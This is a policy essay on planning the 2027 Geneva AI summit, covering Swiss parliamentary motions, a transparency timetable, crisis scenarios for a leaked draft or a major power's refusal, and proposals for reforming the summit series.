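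On 2 October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, asked for more resources and an explicit goal for the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that they wanted the summit to concentrate on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the most capable models and to support a network for independent evaluation and verification.

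On 19 November the Federal Council said it was ready to accept the motions, without giving reasons, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council was due to vote next, and a motion binds the government only if both chambers approve it. Days earlier the government had rejected a motion from Linda De Ventura and 14 colleagues to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding agreement, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). So the government will consider minimum standards but not a treaty.

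If parliament adopts the motions, Rösti will have a smaller win-set. He could tell other delegations that he can't return to Bern with a text like New Delhi's, which never mentions risk. But saying so, like his public wish for a Declaration, would give them something to bargain with.

Some of the preparation is already public. Officials have approved pre-events under the name "Road to Geneva", including a full-day conference on 10 November about how smaller countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI (C4DT, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). A freedom-of-information site has also posted a discussion paper that the foreign ministry wrote for the Federal Council (EDA, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, 2026). Swiss officials should therefore write their internal papers assuming that outsiders will read them.

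GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace consulted outsiders in the spring and published the results in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). They received 55 written submissions and held a roundtable for 42 people, including two officials preparing the summit. Several participants asked how the host would choose the agenda and the guests, and warned against a "closed club". The organisers applied the Chatham House Rule but printed everyone's names, which the Rule strictly protects too. The roundtable list includes people from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business but nobody from a trade union.

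### An illustrative timetable

The plan below is an example, not Swiss policy. It starts in June 2026, twelve months before the summit, so readers can compare its first rows with what Switzerland did.

| When | What the host would do | What Switzerland did, or what else happens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Publish the aims, the budget and who decides on invitations | Announced the dates in July, and the strategy and budget in August |
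| September 2026 | Ask Washington, Beijing, Brussels and other capitals in private about an outline | Rösti named a joint Declaration as the aim |
| December 2026 | Publish the outline, say which parts are still open and invite comments | Motions on extreme risks are before parliament |
| February 2027 | Send the first full draft to every invited government on the same day | |
| March 2027 | Publish an answer to each main proposal in the comments | |
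| April 2027 | Brief parliamentary committees in confidence; agree the terms of pledges with companies in writing | |
| May 2027 | Publish the guest list and the reporting method for each closed session | UN Global Dialogue, New York, 3–4 May |
| 11 June 2027 | Settle the wording of the Declaration | |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Publish the Declaration on the first morning and the chairs' summaries each evening | The summit |
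| July 2027 | Hand the company pledges to an outside scorer | |
| 22 December 2027 | Collect the companies' six-month reports | |
| By June 2028 | Publish the progress report | The United Arab Emirates hosts the 2028 summit |

Asking governments privately for their views matters most now, because late edits could not have saved the Paris statement. Hosts don't publicize these conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Swiss officials have begun them.

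The ten days between 11 June and the opening are for approval in the capitals and in Brussels. Ministers who lack authority to change their government's position will need instructions before they fly. The date also leaves five weeks after the New York meeting, which is enough time to add a reference to whatever governments agree there.

### What to open, what to close and when to publish

| Item | Open or closed | When to publish | Why |
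|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Open | Outline in December, full programme in May | Governments and campaigners can object while the subjects can still change |
| Guest list | Open, with the criteria for choosing | May | Outsiders can see which interests are missing and reporters know whom to ask |
| Draft text | Closed | Final wording only | Sherpas can drop a phrase without a public retreat |
| Government positions | Closed during the talks | A short statement of reasons beside the Declaration | Governments can move, then explain where they ended up |
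| Evidence briefings | Open, except for details that would help an attacker | Slides a week before, with a live webcast | Presenters prepare better and outsiders can catch mistakes |
| Roundtables | Closed, about 12 people each | Chair's summary the same evening | Participants can admit problems that they would hide from reporters |
| Disagreements | Subject open, names closed | In the chairs' summaries | Readers learn what remains unsettled without exposing anyone |
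| Declaration | Open | First morning, with the endorsers so far | Reporters can question ministers about words they have read |
| Company pledges | Terms agreed in private, final text open | Second day, with owner, deadline and signatories | The applause comes with a date for checking |
| Progress report | Scoring closed, results open | By June 2028 | Companies can correct facts but not scores |

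Some of these choices are debatable. Publishing the guest list early helps lobbyists as well as reporters, and some security services will object to it. The host can publish names and organisations in May and leave out travel and seating plans.

### Emergency one: the draft leaks a week before

A newspaper might publish the whole text at 7:00 on Monday 14 June. To prepare for this, the host should get every delegation to agree in April that the host may publish the final version at once if a leak happens after the wording is final.

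By 7:30 a press officer has compared the leaked text with the numbered drafts and identified the version. At 8:00 the host sends every sherpa the same message, saying which version leaked and when the official text will appear. At 8:30 it tells reporters the draft is genuine, because dozens of governments have copies and could disprove a denial.

The host should publish the Declaration at 15:00, when it is 9:00 in Washington and 21:00 in Beijing. If the host published at 9:00, American officials would wake up to questions about a text that their minister might not yet have approved. During the morning, sherpas call the governments that have not finished approving the text, and Rösti calls the chairs of the Swiss parliamentary committees. At 15:00 the Declaration goes online with a page explaining its main choices. At 16:00 the officials who negotiated it take questions, but don't reveal who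 asked for what.

That evening at least one delegation will probably ask for a change. The host should refuse unless every government agrees, since by then anyone can compare versions. If the newspaper has an older draft with disputed phrases still in square brackets, the host should confirm the draft's date and publish only the final wording. If a draft leaks in March, while sherpas are still negotiating, the host should confirm that it is genuine and publish nothing, since officially releasing the bracketed text would turn each disputed phrase into a public position.

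### Emergency two: a major power refuses on the last night

On the evening of 21 June the Declaration is already online with, say, 60 names. The American delegation, which everyone expected to join, says it will not endorse the text unless the host removes a sentence on outside testing.

| Geneva | Washington | The host's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 15:00 | Ask for the exact objection, and whether other words would meet it |
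| 21:30 | 15:30 | Check the sentence against a list, written in April, of those the host will not give up |
| 22:00 | 16:00 | Offer three options: endorse with a published reservation, endorse the Declaration without its annex, or decide later |
| 22:30 | 16:30 | Tell all the other delegations the same thing in one message |
| 23:00 | 17:00 | Have the Swiss minister call someone in Washington with authority to decide |
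| 00:30 | 18:30 | Stop negotiating and draft two press statements, one for each answer |
| 07:30 | 01:30 | Meet the heads of delegation and confirm that the text stands |
| 09:00 | 03:00 | Publish the updated list, with the American reasons if the delegation supplies them |

Deleting the sentence is not an option because all 60 endorsers would have to agree overnight, and in 2025 the EU alone took two days to approve a text whose wording was already final. If keeping the sentence isn't worth losing US endorsement, the host should have found that out in the autumn.

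At 21:00 in Geneva, the time difference helps with Washington, where offices are still open, but hurts with Beijing, where it is 3:00 in the morning. Nobody who could change the Chinese delegation's instructions is likely to be at work before about 9:00 in Beijing, which is 3:00 in Geneva. A host facing a Chinese refusal should leave its offer open until 8:00 the next morning, Geneva time.

Twenty-two governments have gone ahead without either power. On 21 September 2026 they issued a statement, published by the office of Finland's president, saying that AI must remain under human control. They called for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and study of an institution that would convene governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds, according to the French technology site Developpez's *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à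 maintenir l'IA* (2026). Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, but the statement remains open to them. It is more specific than New Delhi's Declaration, though governments with authority over the largest AI developers have not signed it.

### Signs that the balance is wrong

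When a summit puts too much emphasis on show, the signs usually appear first in the press office. On the Friday before the summit, someone can list every planned announcement with the person responsible and a deadline for carrying it out. If only 12 of 40 announcements have both, the other 28 belong in the exhibition brochure rather than the closing speech. Another sign is a minister counting endorsers before anyone can read the text, as happened in New Delhi. Speeches can also take up too much of the programme. Sixty ministers speaking for five minutes each would take five hours, nearly a third of two eight-hour days, and most of those speeches could go online as videos instead.

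Contradictory briefings are the clearest sign that talks are too closed. If two delegations disagree about whether a session reached an agreement, the chair should publish the agreed sentence that evening, and if nobody can produce one, the session reached no agreement.

If the Declaration surprises parliaments, the problems take longer to appear. Swiss legislators will compare it line by line with their motions. The government has not explained why it accepted those motions, so legislators have had to guess what it thinks the motions require. If committee members see the draft in April, they can say what would be unacceptable while sherpas can still change it. Briefing them also raises the risk of a leak.

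Sponsorship can cause suspicion even if sponsors get nothing in return. The industry association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, wrote in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that the partnership lets the association "contribute directly to shaping it". Here "it" could mean the summit, the association's own action plan or Switzerland's wider position on AI. The Federal Council's promise about sponsors would be easier to believe if it published what each partner paid and which closed sessions its staff attended.

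### Three proposals for changing the series

A better communications plan for one summit would not change how the series is run, with a new host each time and no permanent staff. Velasco and colleagues propose changing this in a 2025 memo. The memo is best known for recommending a core track on advanced AI alongside a broad public one, but most of it concerns who runs the summits. The core group would consist of countries that meet published criteria, such as AI capability, authority over leading developers or a concentration of experts. Its members would choose each host from competing bids two years ahead and maintain an agenda covering several years. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", and a small team would stay on between summits. The leading AI companies would take part, possibly as observers.

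A standing team could keep the list of past promises, so a new host couldn't quietly lose it. With a multi-year agenda, readers could tell whether a missing subject had been postponed or dropped. For Geneva, the troika of previous, current and next hosts would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland has already taken a step towards this by inviting the earlier hosts.

It is harder to win support for the criteria. Only core members could bid to host, and Switzerland, which is about to host the summit, might not qualify because it has strong universities but no leading AI developer. Countries outside the core would also have little reason to endorse standards that other governments wrote for them.

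Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, proposes that small expert or regional meetings develop and test solutions, and that large summits then spread those that worked. The institute thinks scientists' meetings can build trust across political divides, and it names Switzerland among the countries that could champion the results. For Geneva, this might mean that five governments try out a common incident form from January to April, then offer it to everyone in June with a list of what went wrong.

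I find no fault with the idea for technical matters, where a trial can show whether something works.

A small group is less suited to questions of principle, because it can't settle how much risk other countries should accept. Other governments may also resent an agreement drafted without them, as they did in Copenhagen, and Chatham House itself warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power. It also accepts that many efforts will fail without Washington and Beijing, whatever the size of the meeting.

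Civil society groups mostly want to change who shapes the agenda. After the New Delhi summit, Konstantinos Komaitis argued in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) for including labour movements, human rights defenders and marginalised communities, and for adding measurable indicators to the principles. He was writing about the UN's Global Dialogue, but his argument applies equally to the summit. Practical suggestions from contributors to the Swiss consultation included fast-track visas and payment for participants from poorer countries, citizens' assemblies, and exercises in which people who disagree must reach a joint position.

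Campaigners can quote the host in support, since it would be awkward for Switzerland to ask less of itself than of others. In July 2026 Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Switzerland was chairing. Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reports that he called for genuinely multi-stakeholder processes, with AI firmly anchored in human rights, and said the UN should set an example in its own practices.

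Rights-based preparation would probably put more about rights in the final text. Judging by the American responses to the Paris and New Delhi texts, that may mean fewer signatures. A host that opens its agenda to campaigners should decide beforehand whether it would accept losing signatures, as France did.

The proposals differ mainly on who should draft the standards for advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues would give that work to a core group inside the summit, while Chatham House would give it to smaller meetings beforehand. Campaigners would want seats in either. A workable plan for Geneva would combine an open agenda, a small trial of one tool in the spring, and an annex for governments willing to adopt that tool. Bidding rules and membership criteria can wait, since the United Arab Emirates is already set to host the 2028 summit.

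### Will a host that wants prestige follow any of this?

Sceptics have a good case, because the first of Switzerland's stated priorities is to attract AI companies, and a government with that aim has little reason to publish a table showing which of them broke their promises. Gerhard Andrey, one of the legislators behind the October call, warned in his column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

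Much of the plan, however, does not require a host to give up prestige. Sending every delegation the same draft, settling the wording early and publishing on the first day all protect the host from embarrassment, so a vain host has as much reason to do them as a conscientious one. Money isn't much of an obstacle either. Four researchers working on the pledges for six months, at 10,000 francs a month each, would cost 240,000 francs, or 4% of the budget.

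Hosts will resist the invitation criteria, the record of disagreements and the progress report, because these can embarrass the host or its guests. Others will have to push for them. Parliament can make the progress report a condition of extra money. Governments can ask for the reporting rules before they accept an invitation, when the host most wants them to come.

Switzerland's modest budget may also help. With six million francs and no heads of government, it can't match the crowds or investment announcements of New Delhi, so it will need another source of prestige. A promise that people can still check in 2028 is one of the few impressive things it can offer. If the government decides against a progress report, a university group can start one in July 2027 using only the published pledges and the companies' websites.
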